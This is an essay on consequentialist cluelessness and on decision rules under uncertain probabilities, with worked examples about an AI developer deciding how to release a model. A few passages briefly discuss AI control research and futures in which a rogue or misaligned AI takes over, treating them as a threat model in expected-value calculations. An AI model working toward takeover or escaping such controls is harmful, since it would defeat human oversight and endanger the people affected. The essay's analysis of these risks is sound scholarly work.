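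3. Nobody has a justified view on whether the unforeseeable consequences of an act are better or worse than those of its alternatives.
4. So nobody has a justified view on which act has the best consequences overall.
5. An adequate moral theory must be able to guide choice.
6. So consequentialism is not an adequate moral theory.

The second premise depends largely on how easily people's actions change who is born. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), many important acts directly affect who comes into existence, and a very large number of trivial acts help to cause such acts. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of stopping to help an old woman across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a short delay means that a different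 sperm fertilises the egg. Everything this child does that the other child would not have done is then a consequence of helping the woman. Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) retells a priest's story that a boy called Johann Kühberger rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

Earlier philosophers had suggested that an act's effects fade with time. Greaves replies that the number of people whose existence depends on the act will grow from one generation to the next. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1. Their sum will be about 80 away from zero on average, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. A foreseeable benefit of 1 would therefore rarely determine which act turned out better. This is also a problem for people who care about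 rights and promises as well as consequences.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves accepts that nobody can know which of two acts will turn out better, but she thinks that people can usually compare expected values instead. Suppose a developer must choose between launching a product on Tuesday and launching it on Wednesday. Either choice could lead, through a chain of chance meetings, to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century. For every such story about Tuesday there is an equally plausible one about Wednesday, so the developer should consider them equally likely. If E is the dictator's birth, it adds

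[P(E | Tuesday) − P(E | Wednesday)] × V(E) = 0

to the difference in expected value, however bad E would be. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness and considers them harmless.

Lenman had rejected this kind of reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities should be considered equally likely when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can produce contradictions. Suppose someone knows only that a book's cover has a single colour. She could reason that the cover is either red or not red, which makes the probability of red 1/2, or that it is one of ten colours, which makes it 1/10. Greaves concedes that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks that some restricted version must be true. Medical researchers rely on a restricted version when they begin a statistical analysis with a "flat" prior, which favours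 no result before the data come in. Joanna Burch-Brown also finds Lenman too pessimistic. In *Clues for consequentialists* (2014), she argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, which gives people a reason to follow the better ones.

The symmetry disappears when someone has specific reasons to expect good effects and other specific reasons to expect bad ones. Greaves calls a choice between A and B a case of complex cluelessness if it meets three conditions:

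- There are some reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of A would tend to be substantially better than those of B.
- There are other reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of B would tend to be substantially better than those of A.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with the time and money they give. Many of them donate to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Preventing child deaths affects the size of the population, though researchers disagree about how much parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population may put more strain on the environment but produce more inventions. Foreign funding for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it themselves. Together, these effects could be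 much larger than the benefit to the children.

Greaves argues that the principle of indifference does not help here. Arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with arguments that it has too few, and someone who finds both inconclusive need not give each conclusion a probability of exactly 50%. Lok Lam Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

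### Sets of probabilities and the unanimity rule

When the evidence does not single out one assignment of probabilities, a person can keep every assignment that it permits. This gives her a set of probabilities, and she can work out the expected value of an act separately for each member of the set. Mogensen combines such sets with a rule that philosophers call maximality and that is easier to remember as the unanimity rule. Act A is better than act B only if A has the higher expected value on every member of the set:

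A is better than B if and only if EV_P(A) > EV_P(B) for every P in the set

An agent may choose any act that no alternative beats in this way. When members of the set rank A and B differently, neither act is better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a tiny improvement to A would make it the better act, but the members will usually still rank the two differently after such an improvement.

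In the worked example, suppose the developer knows only that p, the chance that its tests missed a danger, is between 1% and 30%.

| Option | Expected value at p = 1% | Expected value at p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 89 | −230 |
| Restricted release | 58.9 | 27 |
| Holding the model back | 0 | 0 |

Full release is worth more than restricted release at 1% and less at 30%, so the rule permits both. It does not permit holding the model back, because restricted release is worth more than holding at every value of p in this range. The rule therefore narrows the developer's choice without identifying a single best option. If restricted release were impossible, the rule would permit holding, because full release is worth less than holding at 30%.

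This result holds only if the table includes everything that matters. Suppose either kind of release also has long-run effects, worth anywhere from −100 to +100 compared with holding. Restricted release is then worth between −73 and 158.9, and the rule no longer excludes any of the three options. If the range of long-run effects is wide enough, the developer still can't determine which option to choose, however precisely it estimates p.

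Mogensen argues that donors are in this position. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child, while the Against Malaria Foundation can save a child's life for about $4,500. But on one estimate he cites, lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives, and nobody knows whether bed nets raise or lower that risk by about that much. Mogensen therefore thinks it plausible that at least one member of a reasonable set favours Make-A-Wish, in which case the unanimity rule permits either donation. He admits that he is relying on intuition and cannot prove this. He does not insist on the rule, and is inclined to believe that effective altruists are right about where to give, though he does not know how to defend their conclusion.

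The rule also has the odd consequence that a single dissenting member can change the verdict. Magnus Vinding raises this objection in one of the winning essays from an August 2026 competition for critiques of cluelessness, held by the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). In the worked example, restricted release beats full release on every member with p above about 4%. The rule therefore forbids full release if the developer's range for p starts at 5%, but permits it if the range starts at 3%. Few developers could justify choosing one of these starting points over the other.

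Vinding would replace the yes-or-no verdict with degrees. One formula he suggests divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value by half the combined width of the ranges. The result is about 0.65 in favour of restricted release over full release. A result above 1 would mean that the ranges do not overlap. The philosopher Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubts that anyone can locate the boundaries of a set precisely enough to use such a formula.

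Elliott Thornley objects that the rule permits options that are never best. For example, the developer might also be able to release a partly limited version of the model, worth 70 if the tests are right and −300 if they missed a danger, for an expected value of 70 − 370p. At every p, either full or restricted release has a higher expected value than this, but neither does at every p, so the rule permits the partly limited version. Choosing at random, with a one-in-four chance of full release and a three-in-four chance of restricted release, has an expected value of 70 − 357.5p, which is higher at any p above zero. Thornley concludes that people who reason with sets can still rule out some options and choose among those that are best on some member of the set. Clifton calls the argument neat but considers being best on some member very thin support for an option. He points out that staying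 at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice on one member and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

Several AI developers say they build powerful models partly to learn how to make them safe. This research has some effects that make harm less likely and others that make it more likely.

| Effect of the research | How it may help | How it may harm |
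|---|---|---|
| Researchers study the strongest models | They find faults that weaker models do not have | The developer has to keep training stronger models |
| Models become easier to control | Fewer models act against people's wishes | The models become more useful, and the revenue pays for faster progress |
| Other companies adopt the methods | Their models become safer too | The companies become complacent and take larger risks |
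| More researchers join the field | They solve problems sooner | Some of them leave work that would have reduced the risk more |
| Advanced AI arrives earlier | People get new medicines earlier | Governments and safety researchers have less time to prepare |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a familiar example. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers they prefer. Paul Christiano and others developed the method partly as safety research, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, whose release set off a commercial race. Christiano has argued that the work was worthwhile and sped up AI only slightly. His critics think it sped up AI considerably more.

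Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research project would directly lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. It would also bring advanced AI forward by up to two months, and each month sooner would raise the chance by 0.05 to 0.4 points. The net effect could be anything from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 0.7, so a developer that reports only the direct reduction omits an effect that could outweigh it.

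The developer can sometimes redesign the project to get a clearer answer. For example, it could study a model it already has and publish a test for deceptive behaviour, without making the model more useful. On these numbers, the redesigned project lowers the risk on every member of the set as long as it brings advanced AI forward by less than about a week. Nobody can measure an acceleration that small, but a developer can at least tell which of its projects make its products more valuable.

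This calculation includes only the chance of a catastrophe. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni tries to include the whole long-run future. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, considers research on AI control, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems even if those systems are working against people. He sorts the possible futures into four kinds, in which rogue AI, benevolent humans, malevolent humans or something else determines what happens. The research changes the probability of each kind, and its total effect is

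Σ (change in the probability of a future) × (value of that future)

DiGiovanni made up the numbers to show how easily the sign of the total changes within ranges he considers reasonable. Each row of the table compares two cases.

| What differs between the two cases | Total in the first case | Total in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| A future under benevolent humans is worth 2.0 or 0.2, when one under rogue AI is worth 0.7 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
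| The research lowers or raises the chance of a rogue AI future by half a percentage point | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| A future under benevolent humans gains all the probability that rogue AI loses, or only a fifth of it | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

The first row depends on the possibility that benevolent humans would make a worse future than rogue AI. DiGiovanni allows for this because he judges the future of the whole cosmos impartially, and humans might, for example, think less carefully than AI systems before permanently fixing their values. A developer that gives special weight to people alive now can reasonably ignore that row. The second row is harder to ignore, because research that makes AI companies complacent could raise the chance of a takeover, which would be a disaster for those people too.

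The main dispute is how wide the ranges should be. Greaves and William MacAskill, another philosopher, do not think any reasonable range includes an estimate as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on reducing AI risk. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate the ways such work could backfire. Mogensen is also doubtful, because there is no good evidence that attempts to shape the distant future succeed, and people cannot wait thousands of years to collect it. Nobody has yet shown whether frontier safety research does more good than harm overall. Its effects over the next few years are easier to argue about, especially when it makes no product more useful.

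### Outcomes nobody has thought of

A set of probabilities still requires a list of outcomes. DiGiovanni calls two further gaps in people's knowledge "unawareness". Some outcomes have not occurred to anyone, like the green ball in the earlier urn example. People have thought of others only in outline. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which AI leaves humans a share of space and one in which it leaves them nothing, so an analyst who gives it a single value has to guess how likely each is.

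An analyst can add a catch-all to her list of outcomes to cover everything she has not thought of, but she then needs to give it a value. Suppose she supports campaigns for the welfare of AI systems, and then realises that public sympathy for these systems could help a dangerous one gain power. Besides learning of one new danger, she may have learnt that her list was missing dangers in general, in which case she should also lower the value of the catch-all. DiGiovanni sees no principled way to decide by how much. The possibilities people think of are also a biased sample, because people notice what interests them and what their friends discuss. Someone who likes to act, for example, may think mainly of reasons for acting.

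MacAskill and others answer that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, and so cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni objects that when people discover a new possibility, they learn something about those they have not yet discovered, which breaks the symmetry. This objection means that a developer cannot put zero in the catch-all row and call the result neutral, though it does not show whether the unknown effects are good or bad on balance.

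A later summary, *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), states the argument as three premises. First, to prefer act A to act B because of their consequences for everyone, a person needs grounds to expect that an ideal version of herself, who could add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value. Second, if her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no such grounds. Third, everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is too coarse. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other for the sake of its impartial consequences. The argument does not rule out other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion. If he is right, a developer could still refuse to deceive its users for the sake of honesty, but it could not defend a training run by arguing that it will be good for humanity in the long run.

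### Using a best guess

The most direct reply is that a developer has to decide anyway. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that people have to act on some probability, however uncomfortable they find it to name one. A developer whose range for p is 1% to 30% could settle on 10% and choose restricted release. Greaves accepts that this reply may be correct. On the standard view of probability, a rational person has a precise degree of belief, and her expected values follow from it.

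The philosopher Adam Elga argues for precise probabilities. Suppose a person's probability for rain is a range, from 10% to 80%. Someone offers her two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains, and the second pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it stays dry. If she accepts both, she is certain to gain $5. But each bet has a positive expected value at one end of her range and a negative one at the other, so the unanimity rule permits her to refuse both. With any precise probability, she would accept at least one. Mogensen replies that a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice is permissible. Someone who defends sets of probabilities can therefore tell her to plan ahead, but has to explain why the rule lets her abandon the plan halfway.

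DiGiovanni objects that a precise guess is arbitrary. In the worked example, the developer has no more reason to choose 10% than 3%, and 3% would lead it to release the model fully. The developer has to choose something, but that does not show that its choice has better consequences. Gregory Lewis defends best guesses by pointing out that forecasters' guesses about hard questions in world politics are better than chance. The forecasting tournament described earlier gives his argument limited support, because accuracy on its near-term questions did not show whose guesses about the distant future to trust. A best guess is much easier to defend when the developer expects to learn soon whether it was right.

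### Acting on the visible benefits

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends utilitarianism, thinks that cluelessness does not undermine ordinary judgements. He argues that if nobody knows anything about an act's distant effects, those effects give no reason for or against it. In his view, saving a child has an expected value of one life saved, and anyone who wants to revise that estimate has to show why another is better. Much larger unknown stakes do not make the child's life less valuable.

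Chappell also rejects the premise that an adequate moral theory must be able to guide choice. Suppose someone receives a magic box and learns that opening it will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. She has no idea which, and no theory can help her choose. It would be strange for her to conclude that the holocaust does not matter. Chappell thinks it is sad when people cannot find out how to do good, but that this is no evidence against a theory about what is good. This is a strong answer to Lenman, who was criticizing the theory, but it does not help someone who has to decide whether to open the box.

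Chappell's defence of expected value works best for simple cluelessness. In complex cases, people have information about the distant effects, but it points in both directions. A developer considering whether to publish a model's weights may know of arguments that this would spread power more widely and others that it would arm criminals. It cannot act as if it had no information. Chappell can reply that saving a child is obviously better than not doing so, and that any argument that implies otherwise must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can directly perceive which act has better total consequences, because this depends on a sum far too complicated for intuition. Moreover, few of the choices developers face look as obvious as saving a child.

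### Setting aside the unclear effects

*Bracketing cluelessness* (Clifton, 2025) develops a theory that lets people set aside effects they are clueless about and decide based on the others. It uses sets of probabilities and "locations of value", the places where good or harm occurs, such as individual people. An agent looks for locations where the effects clearly favour one act and leaves out the rest. A donor could then choose bed nets for the children who need them now, without forming a view on the population in a thousand years. The theory therefore tends to favour helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future.

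The answer depends on how the developer groups the effects. Suppose a release would certainly make one person, Xavier, lose 1 unit of welfare. Of two other people, Yasmin and Zoe, one would gain 5 and the other would lose 3, but the developer has no idea which. The effect on each of them is unclear, but together they would certainly gain 2.

- In top-down bracketing, the developer looks for the largest group with a clear result. All three people together gain 1, so it releases the model.
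- In bottom-up bracketing, it considers each person separately. Only Xavier's result is clear, and he loses, so it does not release the model.

A prize-winning essay in the 2026 competition defends the bottom-up method by arguing that our reasons to help people come from individuals, not totals. Mogensen, who judged the competition, thinks this may only move the uncertainty to the question of who counts as the same person when an act changes who is born. Clifton's theory has other unsolved problems. People may disagree about whether the locations should be persons or regions of space and time, and the theory may rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

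Some effects would be easier for developers to set aside than others. A developer deciding whether to block malware requests could consider the people criminals would attack this year and ignore the effects on the 23rd century. But the most worrying effects of frontier safety research may arrive within a few years and harm people already alive. A developer that set aside the acceleration of AI development because it was hard to estimate would be ignoring the main objection to its work. Bracketing also gives a company an incentive to judge its harms unclear and its benefits obvious.

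### Does the argument prove too much?

Greaves points out that many ordinary decisions meet her three conditions. Governments deciding whether to go to war or raise taxes, and people deciding whether to have children or give up caffeine, have good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people live with this, and Greaves thinks constant paralysis over such choices would be close to an illness. She suggests that either effective altruists are wrong to feel so troubled about bed nets, or her conditions do not fully explain what troubles them. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares cluelessness to scepticism about the external world. Philosophers cannot easily refute the sceptic, but few conclude that there is no external world, and Dorsey thinks cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism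 troubles these philosophers.

DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. People know roughly how caffeine affects them and have seen the results of similar decisions, so reasonable ways of filling in the missing details lead to the same choice. He thinks this does not hold for impartial consequences, because people understand the mechanisms much less well and have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. Clifton, Mogensen and DiGiovanni judged the 2026 competition, and none of its 76 essays changed DiGiovanni's mind significantly. This is weak evidence that the critics were wrong, because all three judges had already written in defence of cluelessness.

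A developer's decisions differ a great deal under DiGiovanni's test. A small update to a widely used model resembles the decision about caffeine if the developer counts only the effects on its users over the next few months. The decision to train a much stronger model resembles it far less, because the results may depend on how governments, rivals and the model itself respond. Developers can therefore use the charge of proving too much to defend everyday product decisions, but it is a poor defence of the largest training runs.

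*Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen 2020) offers clueless people another way out of paralysis. It distinguishes choosing the right act from deciding rationally, and argues that a clueless person can often decide rationally by using a heuristic, a simple rule of thumb. DiGiovanni objects that an agent who follows a heuristic for the sake of its consequences needs some reason to believe that it leads to good ones. A developer may have such a reason to trust the rule "release a hosted model to a few customers first", since it can compare earlier releases and see what went wrong. It has much less reason to trust "stay at the frontier so that the research stays relevant", because nobody has seen the long-run results of following that rule.

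## Choosing without a single set of probabilities

When a developer can say only that p, the chance that its tests missed a danger, lies within a range, the unanimity rule often permits several options, and the developer still has to choose one. Statisticians and economists have devised rules for such cases, some of which use no probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the view that rational people maximise expected utility.

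Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option, one that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the hard part is choosing among the options that remain. In the worked example, none of the three options is dominated. Full release is best if the tests are right, and holding is best if they missed a danger. Restricted release is better than holding in the first case and better than full release in the second.

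### Maximin

A developer that follows maximin looks only at the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It maximises

min over s of V(a, s)

where s stands for the possible states of the world. The worst outcomes are −1,000 for full release, −50 for restricted release and 0 for holding, so the developer holds the model back.

The developer would do the same even if full release were worth a billion when the tests are right, because maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. Maximin also ignores most evidence. The economist Charles Manski, in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), points out that someone who chooses a medical treatment by maximin ignores the trial data, whatever they are. Similarly, a thousand clean safety tests would not change the developer's choice unless they ruled the danger out completely.

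Abraham Wald, the statistician who studied the rule in 1950, thought it reasonable when the decision-maker has no probabilities. A defender can also restrict it to choices in which the safe option gives up little and the others could have intolerable outcomes, which is one way to interpret precaution. Even then, the developer has to know which option is safe. Holding has a worst outcome of 0 only because the example leaves out anything bad that might happen without the model. If hospitals needed the model to stop an epidemic, so that the worst outcome of holding was −60, a developer using maximin would choose restricted release.

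### Minimax regret

In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed comparing each outcome with what the decision-maker could have had. The regret of an option in a given state is the value of the best option in that state minus the value of the option chosen:

R(a, s) = max over b of V(b, s) − V(a, s)

The developer finds the largest regret for each option and chooses the option for which this figure is smallest.

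| Option | Regret if the tests are right | Regret if the tests missed a danger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Restricted release | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Holding the model back | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Here the developer chooses restricted release. Unlike maximin, this rule treats a missed benefit as a loss, so holding the model back can also produce regret. But the developer's hopes can have a large effect on the choice. If it believed that full release of a safe model was worth 1,200 instead of 100, the largest regrets would be 1,000 for full release, 1,140 for restricted release and 1,200 for holding. It would choose full release without considering how likely the model was to be dangerous.

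The best-known objection concerns the list of options. Suppose someone proposes a fourth option of holding the model back and funding a large programme to help other companies repair the danger the tests may have missed. This option is worth −200 if there is no danger and +100 if there is.

| Option | Regret if the tests are right | Regret if the tests missed a danger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
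| Full release | 0 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Restricted release | 40 | 150 | 150 |
| Holding the model back | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Repair programme | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The developer rejects the programme but now prefers holding to restricted release, even though the values of those two options have not changed. This breaks a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Removing an option can have a similar effect. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimises regret is indifferent between three of her four possible moves. When one of the three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes such failures as "very widespread" when planners use regret. In a company, whoever draws up the list of options could steer the decision by adding or removing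 some.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Manski replies that Chernoff merely reported a feeling that an undesirable option should not matter. He does not consider the violation a good reason to reject the rule, because a person who minimises regret can generally find a choice that no alternative dominates. The rule also satisfies a weaker condition, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses as an axiom. Under this condition, adding options that are never strictly best in any state does not change the choice among the old ones. The repair programme can affect the choice because it would be the best option if the danger were real.

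Sometimes a new option also provides information about the existing ones. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa imagined a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon because he does not trust the kitchen with a steak. When the waiter says the chef also offers snails and frogs' legs, the diner switches to steak. He detests both new dishes, but he infers from them that the restaurant is probably good. The developer has less reason to change its mind, because it learnt nothing new about restricted release or holding from the proposal.

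### Maxmin expected utility

Maximin and minimax regret both discard whatever the developer knows about p. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), proposed a rule that keeps it. The developer works out the expected value of an option for every member of its set of probabilities, C, and judges the option by the lowest result:

J(a) = min over P in C of EV_P(a)

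It then chooses the option with the highest J.

| Range for p | Full release | Restricted release | Holding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 67 | 56.7 | 0 | Full release |
| 1% to 30% | −230 | 27 | 0 | Restricted release |
| 1% to 60% | −560 | −6 | 0 | Holding |
| 0% to 100% | −1,000 | −50 | 0 | Holding |

The last row is the same as maximin. Both kinds of release lose value as p rises, so the developer acts as if p were certain to be at the top of its range. Two developers with identical test results could therefore reach opposite decisions because one puts the highest reasonable estimate of p at 30% and the other at 60%.

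A developer can also apply minimax regret to a range of probabilities by comparing the options' expected values at each p. For a range of 1% to 60%, the largest regret is about 30 for restricted release, 89 for holding and 560 for full release. The developer would therefore choose restricted release, even where it would hold under maxmin expected utility. Its answer depends on the rule it picks and the width of its range, and it may have little evidence to justify either.

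Maxmin expected utility explains why most people bet as they do on Ellsberg's urn. The lowest expected payment is $33 for bet A and zero for bet B, while it is $33 for bet C and $67 for bet D. A maxmin player therefore prefers A to B and D to C, as most people do. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule by keeping most of the usual conditions on preferences, including completeness, but weakening independence so that it applies only when two gambles are each mixed with the same certain outcome. They also added a condition called uncertainty aversion, which requires that if a person is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, she finds it at least as good to let a coin toss choose the colour. The toss guarantees her a one-in-three chance of winning, whereas either bet alone might have no chance of winning.

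Maxmin also complements the unanimity rule. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler wrote with two colleagues, derives both rules from the same set of probability distributions. A choice is objectively rational if every distribution in the set supports it, which means the person can convince others that she is right. It is subjectively rational if maxmin supports it, which means others cannot convince her that she is wrong. Maxmin never reverses a unanimous verdict, and it ranks the options that unanimity leaves unranked. As *Choice Structures in Games* points out, adding or removing an option does not change how maxmin ranks the others, so it escapes Chernoff's objection.

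### Decisions that come one after another

Rules based on sets of probabilities can go wrong when a person makes several choices over time. Suppose a maxmin player owns bet C, which pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow. Someone offers, for a $10 fee, to exchange it for bet D, which pays the same amount if the ball is black or yellow. The exchange raises her lowest expected payment from $33 to $67, so she accepts. After the draw, an observer tells her whether the ball is yellow. Both bets win if it is. If it is not, she updates every member of her set, which is the standard method according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. The chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so she pays another $1 to exchange D for C. Whatever the colour, she ends up with less money than if she had kept C.

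A player who foresees this will not want the observer's news. By her rule, D is worth $67 if she doesn't hear the news, but hearing it will leave her with a bet that wins exactly when C wins, which is worth $33, so she would pay about $30 not to hear it. This violates a principle that Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, name after the statistician I. J. Good. The principle is that a person who can learn the result of a relevant experiment at no cost before making a final decision should always do so.

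Critics make the same complaint about dilation, in which a person's range of probabilities becomes wider whatever she learns. Suppose she gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads and puts the chance of rain in a distant city between 10% and 90%. If she hears that the coin landed heads if and only if it rained there, her range for heads also becomes 10% to 90%. The same happens if she hears that it landed heads if and only if it stayed dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that such a range leaves out part of what she believes. Here it omits the link she has just learnt between the coin and the weather, which she could still use if she later heard a weather report.

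Looking ahead removes some of the problems. In Elga's example of two bets on rain, a maxmin player who considers each bet alone refuses both and misses a certain $5. If she looks ahead, she sees that she will want the second bet once she has accepted the first, so she takes both. In a reply to Elga, the philosopher Chandler shows that at least one kind of imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's requirement, though other kinds do not.

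Another remedy is to restrict the set. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* sets out conditions for a form of minimax regret that avoids reversals over time. The rule combines a single probability distribution over the evidence with a separate set of probabilities for each possible result. To use it, a developer would have to give each test result a definite probability before running the test, and it may be unable to do that. A developer is unlikely to lose much money to a bookmaker who exploits such reversals. The more realistic danger is that it will refuse free information. If a company expects a new test to widen its range for p and so rule out a planned release, it has a reason not to run the test.

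### Robust decision making

In 1982, while a British fleet sailed towards the Falkland Islands, sceptics at the RAND Corporation challenged colleagues who simulated battles on computers to predict the war. The modellers declined and said that their models were for insight, not prediction. Robust decision making grew partly out of this argument. It is a way of using models that nobody trusts to predict the future. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call a plan robust if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, as judged by people with different values. The method has five steps:

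1. The parties to the decision list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they cannot control, the ways in which these might combine to produce results, and the measures by which they would judge success.
2. Analysts simulate a few plans in hundreds to millions of futures, each with different assumptions. Nobody has to say how likely each future is.
3. The analysts search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
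4. They revise the plan by adding signposts, which are things to monitor, and actions to take if a signpost crosses a threshold.
5. They test the revised plan again, including in new futures designed to break it, and show the parties the remaining trade-offs.

When Lempert and colleagues tried the method on global sustainable development, no fixed plan was robust. A plan that set environmental targets but relaxed them if they became too expensive was more promising.

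The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used the method, with RAND's help, to plan for the Colorado River up to 2060. The river supplies nearly 40 million people. They combined different river flows, six projections of demand and two ways of operating the reservoirs into 23,508 futures. Existing management failed in many of them. It failed in the downstream states when the river's average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged below 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record.

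The planners then tested four lists of projects. Each year a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the flow over the previous five years, and started the next project on the list if the levels or flow were too low. In futures where the supply declined, the two lists that best protected Lake Mead cost about $5.5 to $7.5 billion a year. A list that gave more weight to the environment protected the lake less well and cost $4.75 to $5.25 billion a year. RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) reports that urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination were consistently effective. Adjusting each year still led to too little spending in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

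RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* gives a clearer example of what planners gain by not relying on a forecast. The district's plan depended on WaterFix, an expensive and disputed project to carry water past a river delta. The researchers simulated 4,848 futures, half of them without the project. The plan led to frequent shortages by 2035 in 565 of the 2,424 futures with WaterFix, or 23%, and failed much more often in the futures without it. The project's backers later withdrew their permit application. Nobody had predicted this, but the district already had an analysis of how its plan would perform without the project.

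The 23% depends on which futures the researchers included, so it is not a probability of failure, and adding more dry futures would raise it. Critics of the method can fairly object that analysts bring probabilities back in when they decide which futures are plausible. Probabilities also come back in when someone has to pay for the plan. In later work on the Colorado, Evan Bloom of RAND found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply reached about 30%, the projects on the lists would probably be insufficient. Planners then need only decide whether the chance is above or below that figure.

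An AI developer could start with a much simpler analysis. In the worked example, suppose p ranges from 1% to 50%, and the harm from a missed danger after restricted release ranges from 20 to 500, because customers may leak access to criminals. Restricted release fails, meaning it is worse than holding, when this harm exceeds 60(1 − p)/p. At p = 10% the harm would have to exceed 540, which is above the assumed range, so the plan never fails. At p = 30% it fails if the harm exceeds 140, and at p = 50% if it exceeds 60. The plan therefore fails when a danger is likely and customers cannot contain it. The developer could monitor stolen accounts and attempts at misuse, and decide beforehand how many would lead it to cut off access.

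A full analysis would need a model that links releases to harms, and developers have nothing as reliable as the Bureau's simulation of the river. Researchers have built nine models of cyberattacks that estimate how much AI helps at each stage, but Ziosi and colleagues, in their April 2026 survey, describe risk modelling for frontier AI as nascent. They call the suitability of robust decision making and similar techniques for frontier AI "largely untested", and they consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty.

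The developer would also need signposts that give it time to act. Anyone can measure the level of Lake Mead, and it usually takes years to fall. Information about AI is much patchier. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies disclose little about how people use their models and that contributing to the main databases of AI incidents is voluntary.

### The value of waiting

Signposts are useful only to someone who still has a choice when the warning comes. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions such as building on wild land. They showed that a planner who ignores the fact that better information is coming will be too quick to build. Keeping the land wild has additional value because the planner can use the information later. Economists call this quasi-option value.

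The worked example shows this if its outcomes are spread over two years. A fully released model is worth +50 a year if it is safe and −500 a year if it is dangerous. The developer learns which it is at the end of the first year. It cannot recall published weights, but it can withdraw a hosted service, which is assumed for simplicity to have the same yearly value.

| Plan | Total value if safe | Total value if dangerous | Expected value | At p = 5% |
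|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | +100 | −1,000 | 100 − 1,100p | 45 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if safe | +50 | 0 | 50 − 50p | 47.5 |
| Host the model now, withdraw it if dangerous | +100 | −500 | 100 − 600p | 70 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer choosing only between publishing now and never publishing would publish whenever p was below about 9%. If it can also wait and learn, it should publish now only when p is below about 4.8%. At p = 5%, waiting a year and then publishing regardless of the evidence would be worth 22.5, while waiting and using the evidence to decide would be worth 47.5. The difference, 25, is the quasi-option value. Hosting the model is better still at p = 5%, because the developer keeps both the first year's benefits and the ability to stop. A developer choosing between hosting and waiting should wait only if p is above about 9%.

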